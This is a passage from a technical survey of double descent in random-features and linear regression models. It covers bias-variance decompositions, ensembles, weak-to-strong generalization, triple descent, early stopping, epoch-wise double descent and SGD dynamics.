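With the best λ at each width N, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily as N grows. Mei and Montanari found this by evaluating their formula at n/d = 10 for a high and a low signal-to-noise ratio. They expect it to hold more generally but do not prove it. This result is consistent with the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues on random projections.

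At λ = 10⁻³, the size of the output weights, measured by (N/d)‖a‖², rises up to the threshold, then falls and levels off at a constant. The training error falls throughout. These results support Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent.

Mei and Montanari's ridgeless results hold λ > 0 fixed while N, n and d go to infinity, and only then let λ go to zero. A practitioner who fits the data exactly instead sets λ to zero at finite size. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the two orders of limits give the same answer, but they did not prove it, so their statements about interpolation strictly concern models that nearly interpolate.

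### The gap between a finite network and its infinite limit

Another way to understand the second descent is to start from the infinitely wide network, whose predictions depend on a fixed kernel, and ask what finite width changes. *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, by El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, does this for networks of any depth in which only the last hidden layer has finite width N. As in Fan and Wang's rule, finite width spreads out the eigenvalues of the infinite network's kernel matrix. The paper's test-error formula depends on the spread-out eigenvalues s through the averages of 1/(s + λ) and 1/(s + λ)². As n/N → 0, the spreading disappears and the error approaches that of the infinite network.

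This result agrees with Mei and Montanari's formula, in which T∞ is the infinite network's error and U·n/(N − n) is the error added by finite width. It also applies under much weaker assumptions about the data, but it gives an explicit curve only if one knows the kernel's spectrum.

### Random Fourier features

The peak occurs where the number of features equals the number of samples n, and the number of features can differ from the number of weight vectors N. Random Fourier features, for example, are a popular way to approximate a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). They include both cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for each Gaussian weight vector w, so N weight vectors give 2N features and the peak is at N/n = 1/2.

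Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, derived the training and test errors in the proportional limit. The standard justification for random Fourier features is that, for fixed data, every entry of FFᵀ/N converges to the corresponding entry of the Gaussian kernel matrix as N grows. If n grows along with N, the entries still converge, but the eigenvalues do not converge to those of the kernel matrix, as with sample covariance matrices, so the kernel matrix predicts the regression's errors poorly.

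The correction takes the form of a deterministic equivalent for the resolvent (FFᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹:

[(N/n)(K_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + K_sin/(1 + δ_sin)) + λI]⁻¹.

K_cos and K_sin are the parts of the Gaussian kernel matrix that come from the cosines and the sines. Each δ is the trace of its K times the deterministic equivalent, divided by n, so the two δ's solve a pair of coupled equations. They play the same role as the single δ in linear regression. When N is much larger than n, both go to zero and the result reduces to the Gaussian kernel case. When λ is tiny, they are of order 1 for 2N > n and of order 1/λ for 2N < n. Liao and colleagues regard double descent as a consequence of this abrupt change between two phases.

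The training-error formula treats the data as fixed and needs only bounds on their size, so it can be evaluated on real images. With n = 1,000 MNIST images of threes and sevens and N between 250 and 2,000 weight vectors, it matched the measured training errors almost perfectly, while the Gaussian kernel's predictions were far off, especially for N < n. The test-error formula assumes that smooth functions of a sample concentrate around their averages. In an experiment with 500 images, the predicted and measured test-error curves both peaked at 2N = n for λ = 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, and fell smoothly for λ = 1 and 10.

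The peak also depends on the test data being new. Liao and colleagues tested the network at 2N = n on training images with slight noise added. The test error stayed as low as the training error while the noise variance was below λ, and grew in proportion to the variance above that.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2026, researchers used random-features models to study weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and co-authors had described the effect in 2023, when they trained a version of the language model GPT-4 on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2 and it outperformed GPT-2. It is not obvious why a model trained only on flawed labels should outperform the model that produced them.

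In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) use a random-features network with N features and unlimited training data as the teacher, so only its width limits it. The student is infinitely wide. It starts from zero and learns the teacher's predictions by gradient descent with very small steps, stopping at a chosen time t. They let N grow as a power of d, because a network in the proportional limit could learn only linear functions.

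Let s₁, s₂, … be the eigenvalues of the infinite network's kernel, and let bₖ be the target's coefficient along the k-th eigenfunction, with the squares of the bₖ adding up to 1. The teacher's effective ridge κ solves

Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + κ) = N,

which is the equation for ridgeless regression with the number of samples replaced by the number of features. The teacher's error is Σₖ bₖ²κ/(sₖ + κ). As in ridge regression, the teacher misses components with eigenvalues well below κ.

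The student learns the k-th component on a time scale of 1/sₖ. If the target's components have large eigenvalues, the student learns them early. Most of the teacher's mistakes lie in directions with eigenvalues near κ or below, which the student copies much later. Stopping training in between keeps the signal and leaves out most of the mistakes. With unlimited training, the student reproduces the teacher.

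The student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, which limits the gain. The student's error is never below Σₖ bₖ²κ²/(sₖ + κ)², which is an average of the squares of κ/(sₖ + κ) with weights bₖ² that add up to 1. The teacher's error is the average of κ/(sₖ + κ) with the same weights, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average.

Oliveira and Paquette show that, for ReLU features, a well-chosen stopping time reaches this bound up to a constant factor when the target is a single spherical harmonic, the sphere's analogue of a polynomial of one fixed degree. For a target of degree 2 and N = d³, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². Simulations with d up to 28 agreed closely with the formulas. However, the formulas are derived for Gaussian features, and the ReLU result assumes that ReLU features behave the same way.

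The student can't recover parts of the target that the teacher can't represent. Suppose the target also has a degree-4 component that accounts for a fraction of order 1/d of its variance. A teacher with d³ features misses this component almost completely, so the teacher's and student's errors are both at least of order 1/d, no matter when training stops.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives both models finite width, finite data and a ridge penalty in place of early stopping. It derives a formula for the student's error and proves a bound on how far the formula can be from the true error. The bound is additive, so it is informative only when the student's error is not too small, but the formula also matched experiments on MNIST.

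They then assume that the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients fall off as power laws, and compare how fast the teacher's and student's errors shrink as the teacher's sample size grows. If the teacher's error comes mainly from variance, for instance because its penalty is too small, a suitable student always improves the rate. The student can even reach the best possible rate when the teacher's error does not shrink at all. But if the teacher's width and penalty are optimal, no student trained only on the teacher's labels achieves a faster rate.

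## Which randomness causes the peak, and why there can be several peaks

Mei and Montanari proved that both the bias and the variance of a random-features model diverge at the interpolation threshold N = n. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied almost the same model without a ridge penalty and proved that its bias is finite at the threshold and never rises as the network widens. Both theorems are correct because they use different definitions of bias, and the choice of definition affects what we take to be the cause of the peak.

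### Two definitions of bias

The predictions of a random-features model depend on three random draws: the first-layer weights P, the sampled inputs X, and the label noise ε. The bias depends on which of these draws we average the predictions over.

Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise ε and hold the inputs X and weights P fixed. Their bias is therefore the model's entire error on noiseless labels, including error from an unlucky draw of weights or inputs. Adlam and Pennington average over all three, so they count error that changes from draw to draw as variance.

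The calculation for linear regression also averaged over the noise alone, but this matters little there because neither part of the resulting bias diverges. Past the threshold, that bias, r²(1 − 1/γ), is the sum of a fully averaged bias of r²(1 − 1/γ)² and a variance of r²(1 − 1/γ)/γ due to the inputs.

Adlam and Pennington argue that bias should measure the wrong assumptions built into a model, and it is hard to see why those should get worse and then better as a network widens. Mei and Montanari's definition has the advantage that the variance is zero when the labels have no noise, and it is reasonable if we treat the random features as fixed. In a trained network, though, the random features stand for the random initial weights, which change every time we train.

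### Splitting the variance

Averaging over everything moves the peak into the variance, but a single variance does not tell us which draw is responsible. To see why this is a subtle question, suppose that there are only two possible initializations and two possible data sets D, all equally likely. On some test input the four trained networks predict:

| | Data set A | Data set B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
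| Initialization 1 | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| Initialization 2 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Average | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The variance of the four predictions is 21. Averaging over data sets gives 11 for one initialization and 9 for the other, a variance of 1. Averaging over initializations gives 12 for one data set and 8 for the other, a variance of 4. The remaining 16 comes from the combination of the two, because initialization 1 gives a high prediction with data set A and a low one with B, while initialization 2 does the opposite.

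For a prediction ŷ, Adlam and Pennington define

- V_P = Var(E[ŷ | P]),
- V_D = Var(E[ŷ | D]),
- V_PD = Var(ŷ) − V_P − V_D,

and average each over test inputs. In the example these are 1, 4 and 16. V_PD is called an interaction term, and it is never negative. With more sources, every subset of them gets its own term, and the terms for all subsets of a group add up to the variance that the group explains jointly. Adlam and Pennington prove that no other decomposition has this property and treats all the sources alike. Statisticians use the same idea in the analysis of variance.

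The more common method splits off one source at a time, and the result depends on the order. If we take the data first in the example, they explain 4, and we attribute the other 17 to initialization. If we take initialization first, it explains 1, and we attribute the other 20 to the data.

This ambiguity affected earlier work. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports that measured bias and variance can both fall as trained networks widen, and it splits the variance into a part due to sampling and a part due to optimization. Adlam and Pennington show that, for random features, this kind of split puts the whole peak in the optimization part, while splitting in the opposite order puts it in the sampling part.

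### Where the peak comes from

Splitting the data into X and ε gives seven variance terms. Two of them, V_ε and V_Pε, are zero in the proportional limit because the noise has no systematic effect on the prediction when we average over the inputs. (The printed formulas for V_Pε and V_PXε condition on X and ε in one place where they should condition on P and ε.)

Adlam and Pennington computed the other five exactly, after replacing the nonlinear features with their Gaussian equivalent. Their main example uses the tanh activation, n = 16d, a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and no ridge penalty. The table gives the values of their formulas for this case, in thousandths of the signal variance r².

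| N/n | Bias | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 23.5 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 0.002 | 49.9 | 0.66 | 89.3 | 145.4 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 0.002 | infinite | 0.66 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.002 | 45.1 | 0.66 | 100 | 150.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.002 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

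Only V_PX and V_PXε diverge, so the peak comes from the interaction between the weights and the inputs. Near N = n the feature matrix is almost square and has some tiny singular values, which amplify any error in the labels. The amplified directions depend on W and X jointly. If we fix either one and average over the other, these directions keep changing and the amplified errors cancel.

Label noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it. When the noise variance is 1 percent of the signal's, the error at N = 1.1n is 150.2. Without noise, the last two variance terms vanish and the error there falls to 49.6, but it still diverges at N = n because V_PX does.

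The table also resolves the conflict over bias. Mei and Montanari's bias is the sum of the fully averaged bias, V_P, V_X and V_PX. At N = 0.9n this sum is 55.4, almost all of it from V_PX, while the fully averaged bias is 0.03.

Past the threshold, the test error is again T∞ + U·n/(N − n). The three terms that involve P add up to exactly U·n/(N − n). The other terms, together with σ², add up to T∞, the error of an infinitely wide network. So the test error falls in the second descent only because the effect of the random initial weights shrinks.

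d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, reached a similar picture with an ordered decomposition. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, and checked the results against simulations with d = 200. They take out the variance due to label noise, then that due to initialization, and then that due to sampling.

In the symmetric notation, their noise variance is V_Xε + V_PXε, their initialization variance is V_P + V_PX, and their sampling variance is V_X. They therefore attribute the peak to noise and initialization. They find that the bias and sampling variance are finite at the threshold and constant beyond it.

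These values all agree with Adlam and Pennington's. But the conclusion that initialization, not sampling, causes the noiseless peak depends on the order in which the sources of variance are removed. Removing sampling before initialization would assign V_PX to sampling.

### Averaging many networks

The two accounts give the same prediction for an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random weights. The symmetric decomposition also covers averages over data sets, and the calculation is short. Any prediction can be written as

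ŷ = mean + a(P) + b(D) + c(P, D),

where a and b average to zero, and c averages to zero over P for every fixed D and over D for every fixed P. The variances of a, b and c are V_P, V_D and V_PD. In the example with four networks they are ±1, ±2 and ±4.

If we train a network for every combination of k_P initializations and k_D independent data sets and average all the predictions, the average of a has variance V_P/k_P, and the average of b has variance V_D/k_D. The k_P·k_D values of c are uncorrelated, even when they share a data set or an initialization, so their average has variance V_PD/(k_P k_D). The bias does not change.

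Increasing either number therefore shrinks the interaction, and with it the peak. Adlam and Pennington confirmed this in simulations with d = 8,192, n = 16,384 and a tiny ridge penalty. Without a penalty, the limiting error at exactly N = n is still infinite for any finite number of networks, but the peak gets narrower as we add networks.

An ensemble of K networks on one data set has an error past the threshold of

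T∞ + (U/K)·n/(N − n).

An ensemble of enough networks performs as well as a single infinitely wide network, but it does not use features as efficiently as possible. In the example, ten networks with N = 1.1n features each have a joint excess error of 15.6, while one network with all 11n features has an excess error of 2.2.

An ensemble of smaller networks can do better than one larger network when the larger network is near the threshold. For example, two networks with N = n/2 do better than one with N = n. d'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that an ensemble takes less computation to fit, since ridge regression requires inverting an N × N matrix. In a case with n = d, they found that a very large ensemble with almost no penalty beat a single network with the best penalty at every width.

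Averaging over data sets, known as bagging, leaves the bias and V_P, which add up to about 5 near the threshold in the example. The formula requires independent data sets, but in practice people usually bag by resampling one data set. The resulting samples overlap, so the formula applies only roughly.

If we can train only a fixed number of networks and have enough data, the best ratio k_D/k_P is V_D/V_P. In the example, this means about 35 initializations for every data set at N = 0.25n, and about 1.4 data sets for every initialization at N = 10n.

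### A second peak when all the weights are trained

In the random-features model, N is both the width and the number of trained parameters. A two-layer network of width N with both layers trained has N(d + 1) parameters, so the number of parameters reaches n long before the width does. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found that the test error can peak both where the number of parameters reaches n and where the width does.

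They studied ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel of a finite-width network at initialization. The n × n kernel matrix is a sum K₁ + K₂, where K₁ comes from the first-layer weights and K₂ from the output weights. K₁ has rank at most Nd, so it can reach full rank once N ≈ n/d, where the number of parameters matches the number of samples. K₂ is FFᵀ/N, the kernel of the random-features model, and cannot reach full rank until N = n. Such matrices tend to have very small eigenvalues when they just reach full rank, so the test error may peak near both widths.

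Adlam and Pennington calculated the exact error in the proportional limit, which covers the region around N = n. There are so many first-layer weights at that width that most of the randomness in K₁ averages out. It behaves like

τ²[(η′ − ζ)I + ζXXᵀ/d],

where τ² is the variance of the initial output weights and η′ is the average of f′(z)² for a standard normal z. The multiple of the identity acts as a ridge penalty. For the ReLU and τ² = 1 it is 0.25, compared with an average eigenvalue of about 0.34 for K₂. This turns the infinite peak of the random-features model at N = n into a finite bump. When they lowered τ², which weakens K₁, the bump grew into a tall spike. They concluded that K₂ is the source of the second peak.

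The theory does not cover widths near n/d, so the evidence that both peaks occur in one model comes from the rank argument and experiments. With n = 6,000, d = 750, ReLU units and noiseless labels, the peaks should be near N = 8 and N = 6,000. In the experiments, the error had a peak near the smaller width and a bump near the larger one, both for kernel regression and for a network trained by gradient descent. The two error curves differed at moderate widths, where the kernel changes during training, and converged at large widths.

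The widest network usually had the lowest error. But in one configuration with label noise of variance 4, the best width lay between the two peaks.

Near N = n, no term in the variance decomposition diverges, but V_P, V_PX and V_PXε all have a bump slightly before this point. All three involve P, so averaging over initializations should remove the bump. Averaging over data sets should remove the bumps in V_PX and V_PXε but leave the one in V_P.

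### Peaks at n = d and n = N

A different pair of peaks can appear when we keep the network fixed and add data. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, showed that the error of a random-features model with N > d can peak at n = d and again at n = N. The peak at n = N is the interpolation peak, and the one at n = d is what remains of the peak in linear regression on the raw inputs.

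Gaussian equivalence explains why both peaks can occur. The linear part of the feature matrix has rank at most d, so its smallest nonzero eigenvalues come closest to zero at n = d. The noise part has full rank, and its smallest eigenvalues approach zero at n = N. At n = d the noise part keeps the eigenvalues of the whole matrix away from zero, so the peak there is finite.

The peak's height depends on the linear fraction ζ/η. A very wide network has a self-induced ridge penalty of (d/n)(η/ζ − 1), so the formula for linear regression gives its error. The table shows the excess error for r² = 1 and σ² = 5, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, with no explicit penalty.

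| n/d | Linear (ζ/η = 1) | tanh (0.93) | Centred ReLU (0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.06 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.70 | 1.92 |
| 1 | infinite | 7.03 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.88 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

A more nonlinear activation lowers the peak at n = d. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that, at finite width, it also raises the peak at n = N. Without label noise, the error for tanh in the same formula has no peak and falls steadily from 0.75 at n = d/4 to 0.008 at n = 2d.

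In their plots, which used a penalty of 0.1, the n = d peak stood out only when the noise exceeded the signal and ζ/η was above about 0.8. This is an extreme setting. Every error in the table is above 1, the error from always predicting zero.

The peak at n = d does not come from the initial weights, because it is already present in the infinitely wide network. In Adlam and Pennington's terms it belongs to V_Xε, so averaging over independent data sets can remove it but averaging over initializations can't. Likewise, in d'Ascoli and colleagues' formulas for ReLU features with N = 100d, averaging ten models flattened the peak at n = N but left the one at n = d unchanged. Raising the ridge penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ had the same effect.

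They explain this by saying that the nonlinearity already regularizes the n = d peak. That is true of small penalties, but a larger one can still help. For tanh with n = d and σ² = 5, the nonlinearity supplies a penalty of 0.075, while the best penalty is 5, which reduces the error from 7.03 to 0.85.

Correlated inputs can add peaks. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite a linear regression example from Nakkiran and colleagues in which half of the 30 inputs have variance 10 and half have variance 1. The error peaks at n = 15 samples, just enough to fit the high-variance inputs, and again at n = 30. Others have designed covariance matrices that produce any desired number of peaks.

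### Tests on trained networks

d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for the same two peaks in networks with three layers of trained weights and d = 196 Gaussian inputs. The labels came from a random network of similar depth, with added noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, tanh networks had one peak at n = d and another where n matched the number of parameters. Replacing tanh with the ReLU made the n = d peak much weaker, as the theory predicts. Averaging ten networks, or adding weight decay (a ridge penalty on all the weights), reduced the interpolation peak much more than the peak at n = d.

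On real images (MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels), the random-features model still had peaks at n = d and n = N. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, however, had a broad region of high error at n < d instead of a clear peak at n = d. Their interpolation peak occurred at a sample size that grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

Ensembles provide a sharper test of the theory. In the random-features model without a penalty, the error of a large ensemble should be flat past the threshold, because the remaining terms no longer depend on width. d'Ascoli and colleagues checked this with five-layer networks trained to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, using ten principal components of each image. They multiplied the network's output by a constant to control how far the weights moved during training.

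With a constant of 100, the weights stayed close to their starting values, and the error of a 20-network ensemble was roughly flat beyond the threshold at about 30 units per layer. With a constant of 10, the weights moved more, and the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The paper suggests that the narrower networks benefited from learning useful features, which a model with a frozen first layer cannot do.

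## How test error changes during training

The errors calculated so far are for a model at the end of training. For a linear model, we can also calculate the test error throughout training, because gradient descent fits the coefficient along each eigenvector of the covariance matrix at its own rate.

### Gradient flow in a linear model

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For linear regression that starts from zero coefficients, it follows

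dβ̂/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/n.

Gradient descent with small steps of size α reaches time t after t/α steps. Along an eigenvector of M = XᵀX/n with eigenvalue s, the coefficient closes the gap to its least-squares value at rate s, so by time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the expected squared error of this coefficient as

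b²e^(−2ts) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−ts))²/s,

where b is its true value. The first term is the squared bias, which shrinks during training. The second is the variance, which grows towards the least-squares value σ²/(ns).

If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the excess test error is the sum of these errors over all p eigenvectors. In the proportional limit, with γ = p/n and μ for the Marchenko–Pastur law, it is

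r²∫e^(−2ts)dμ(s) + σ²γ∫(1 − e^(−ts))²/s dμ(s).

Both integrals follow from the resolvent. By Cauchy's formula, a smooth (analytic) function f satisfies f(s) = −(1/2πi)∮f(z)/(s − z)dz, where the loop runs counterclockwise around s. Averaging over the eigenvalues turns 1/(s − z) into the Stieltjes transform m(z), so

∫e^(−2ts)dμ(s) = −(1/2πi)∮e^(−2tz)m(z)dz.

The variance has the same form, with (1 − e^(−tz))²/z in place of the exponential. Time appears only in these functions, and all the randomness is in m(z).

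When the inputs are correlated, the bias is βᵀe^(−tM)Σe^(−tM)β, and since Σ does not commute with M, each exponential needs its own loop. The integrand contains Q(x)ΣQ(y), so the calculation requires this product for every pair of points x and y on the loops, while ridge regression required it only at x = y = −λ.

### Why early stopping helps

This example uses n = 100 samples, σ² = 1, and two eigenvectors of M with eigenvalues 2 and 0.0025. The smaller eigenvalue is typical of the lower edge of the spectrum at γ = 0.9. The true coefficient along each eigenvector is 1. The last column gives the total error of ridge regression with λ = 1/t.

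| Time t | Error, s = 2 | Error, s = 0.0025 | Total | Total, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.995 | 1.017 | 1.108 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| 89 | 0.005 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 3.377 | 3.382 | 2.127 |
| infinite | 0.005 | 4 | 4.005 | 4.005 |

Gradient flow learns the well-measured coefficient almost immediately. It takes hundreds of time units to learn the other one, and most of what it fits there is noise. Stopping at t = 89 avoids most of that noise.

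Ali and colleagues show that the stopped estimate exactly solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each eigenvector. The penalty for an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is s/(e^(ts) − 1), which is about 1/t when s is much smaller than 1/t and nearly zero when s is much larger. They also prove that, for any data matrix and any β, the expected squared error of the stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The bias is never larger than ridge's, because e^(−ts) ≤ 1/(1 + ts). Gradient flow keeps at most about 1.3 times the fraction of the least-squares coefficient that ridge keeps, so its variance is at most 1.69 times ridge's. The largest ratio in the table is 1.59, at t = 1,000. If both methods are tuned optimally and we average over the direction of β, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

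At the interpolation threshold (γ = 1), with r² = 5 and σ² = 1 as before, the limiting formula gives a minimum excess error of 1.84 near t = 3, compared with 1.79 for the best ridge penalty. With further training, the error grows without bound, roughly as 0.66√t, because smaller and smaller eigenvalues contribute to it.

### Random features at every moment of training

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, extended this calculation to the random-features model. Their network predicts Fa/√N, and its output weights a start as random numbers with standard deviation τ. The labels are a linear function of the inputs with variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². With a penalty (λ/N)‖a‖², gradient flow gives

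da/dt = −(FᵀF/N + δI)a + Fᵀy/√N, where δ = λn/N.

Gaussian equivalence then reduces the test error to three quantities: the squared length of a, the overlap between β and the linear function that the network has learned, and the squared length of that function. The first two can each be computed with a single loop. The third is proportional to aᵀWWᵀa, where WWᵀ sits between two functions of FᵀF, so computing it requires the two-variable resolvent Q(x)(WWᵀ/d)Q(y), with Q now the resolvent of FᵀF/N.

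Bodin and Macris found the limit of the test error using a linear pencil, a matrix of 13 × 13 blocks built from simple random matrices. Its inverse contains the required matrix products as blocks. The traces of the inverse's blocks satisfy a closed system of 169 equations. Only 39 of these are nontrivial, and computer algebra reduces them to 10. The errors at time t are integrals over the resulting spectral densities. The derivation assumes that the random quantities concentrate around their averages, so it is not a complete proof, but it agrees with simulations. One check, at infinite time, used d = 5,000, μ₁ = 10, μ⋆ = 1, N = 2d, τ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01.

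They evaluated the formulas in three main settings:

| Varied along with time | μ₁, μ⋆ | Fixed sizes | τ | σ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width N | 0.5, 0.3 | n = 3d | 2 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Samples n | 0.9, 0.1 | N = 2d | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Penalty λ | 0.5, 0.3 | N = 6d, n = 3d | 2 | 0.5 | several values |

When the width varies, the test error passes through a minimum near N = n between t = 1 and t = 10, before the peak there has formed. The peak is fully visible at t = 10¹⁰. When the sample size varies, peaks develop at n = d and n = N, and the one at n = d appears earlier. This fits the spectrum, since the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are larger at n = d than at n = N, and larger eigenvalues affect the error sooner.

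In very wide networks, the test error drops to a plateau and then drops again long after the training error has settled. The equation for a suggests why. If N > n, FᵀF is zero in some directions, so the data never change the initial random weights there. Those weights do not affect the training predictions, but they add noise to predictions on new inputs. Only the penalty removes them, at the slow rate δ.

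In the last setting, where N = 2n, a small penalty produces epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. The rise is a long bump instead of a sharp peak, and the second descent begins only after exponentially longer training. The slow decay of the initial weights may contribute here too, since τ is large.

### Epoch-wise double descent

Nakkiran and co-authors had reported this pattern in deep networks. They proposed that longer training, like added width, increases the number of samples a model can fit and so moves it through the interpolation threshold. The linear model gives little support to this idea. With uncorrelated inputs and ordinary label noise, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s stops falling at t = ln(1 + s/λ*)/s, where λ* = γσ²/r² is the best ridge penalty. This time is never later than 1/λ*, so the error can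 only rise after t = 1/λ*.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer a different explanation. When n is much larger than the number of inputs, the excess error after t steps of size α is close to a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each input:

sᵢbᵢ²(1 − αsᵢ)^(2t) + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − αsᵢ)^t)²,

where sᵢ is the variance of input i. Each curve reaches its minimum at a time that depends on αsᵢ. If the minima are far apart, the sum can fall twice.

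Their example has two inputs with variances 1 and 0.0225, coefficients 1.5 and 10, and step size α = 0.05. Both inputs contribute equally to the label, but gradient descent learns one about 44 times faster. With σ²/n = 2, a large value that makes the effect easy to see, the formula gives an excess error that falls to 3.23 after 16 steps, rises to 3.83 after about 76, falls to 3.06 after about 670, and finally rises to 4. If the step size for the slow input is 44 times larger, the errors from both inputs reach their minimum at the same time, and the total falls to 2.12 after 15 steps. The second descent in this example is therefore a sign of inefficient training, and adjusting the step sizes works better than waiting for it.

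This mechanism does not require more parameters than samples. Heckel and Yilmaz also found it in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent random labels, whose convolutional layers learn faster than its last layer. Adjusting the layers' step sizes removed the second descent and lowered the minimum test error reached during training. The same adjustment worked for ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network.

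In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) analyze a linear model in which label noise affects only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1, the mean of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Training therefore fits the noisy directions early and the clean, informative ones late. This noise is artificial because it depends on the training inputs, but it allows the test error to be written as an explicit integral against the Marchenko–Pastur law.

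In this model, epoch-wise double descent occurs only near p = n and above a threshold amount of noise. With still more noise, the second descent no longer reaches a lower test error than the first, and early stopping is best. Stephenson and Lee tested these predictions on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using up to 10 percent random labels and ten random seeds. The wider networks showed a second descent once the noise exceeded about 2.5 percent, but at higher noise levels it did not reach a lower error than the first. Removing slow-to-learn features from the images eliminated the double descent but increased the final error, as one would expect if those features were informative.

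*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also attributes epoch-wise double descent to features being learned on different time scales. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) adds that training two layers also allows it in a situation that does not arise in ordinary linear regression.

### Stochastic gradient descent

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of samples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, calculated its effect on least squares without assuming tiny steps. They show that batch sampling adds random noise to the coefficients. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue x, the variance of this noise is proportional to x and to the current training loss, and the noise's effect on the squared error then fades at rate 2αx.

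Let L(t) be half the mean squared training error after t passes over the data, and let L₀(t) be its value under gradient flow. In the proportional limit,

L(t) = L₀(t) + α²γ∫₀ᵗ h(t − u)L(u)du, where h(t) = ∫x²e^(−2αtx)dμ(x).

This is a Volterra equation, in which the unknown function also appears inside an integral over its own past. It depends on the step size α, the ratio γ = p/n, the spectrum μ, the noise variance and the initial distance from β. Its solution is a single curve that each run follows. The batch size does not affect the curve, provided that it grows more slowly than n^(1/5). The proof requires the eigenvectors of the data to point in uniformly random directions, but the curve also matched simulations with n = 1,000 on random ReLU-type features, which violate this condition.

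For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, SGD converges if α < 2/γ. When γ < 1, its final training loss is 1/(1 − αγ/2) times that of gradient flow, because the gradient noise persists. SGD also raises the final excess test error by αγ times its final training loss. For γ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and α = 1, the excess test error is about 1.17, compared with 1 for gradient flow. When γ > 1, the training loss goes to zero, so the gradient noise does too.

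The convergence rate changes abruptly at a critical step size,

α* = 2/(√γ(γ − √γ + 1)).

When the step size α is below α*, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue sets the rate, so doubling the step size doubles the speed. Above α*, gradient noise limits the rate instead. For γ = 0.5, α* is about 3.57, and the loss approaches its limit at a rate of about 0.61 per pass. At α = 3.9, close to the upper limit of 4, the rate is only about 0.19. Paquette and colleagues found that α* predicted the best step size well.

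### Dynamical mean-field theory

Contour integrals work because the matrix that drives training stays fixed. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for large disordered systems such as magnetic alloys, does not require a fixed matrix. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) reviews the method and its relation to the resolvent.

Dynamical mean-field theory replaces the full system with the random evolution of one typical coefficient and describes that evolution with two functions. The response function R(t, t′) measures how much a small push to a coefficient at time t′ changes it at time t. The correlation function C(t, t′) is the average product of a coefficient's errors at the two times, so C(t, t) gives the excess test error for uncorrelated inputs.

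In linear regression, the response depends only on the delay u = t − t′ and equals (1/p) tr e^(−Mu). Its Laplace transform is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λu)R(u)du = (1/p) tr(M + λI)⁻¹ = m(−λ),

the Stieltjes transform at z = −λ. To calculate it, Bordelon and Pehlevan add one input and one sample and track how the small disturbance feeds back. The result, λm = 1 − m/(1 + γm), is a rearrangement of the Marchenko–Pastur equation. If γ > 1, the response levels off at 1 − 1/γ, the fraction of zero eigenvalues, because the data never correct a push in those directions.

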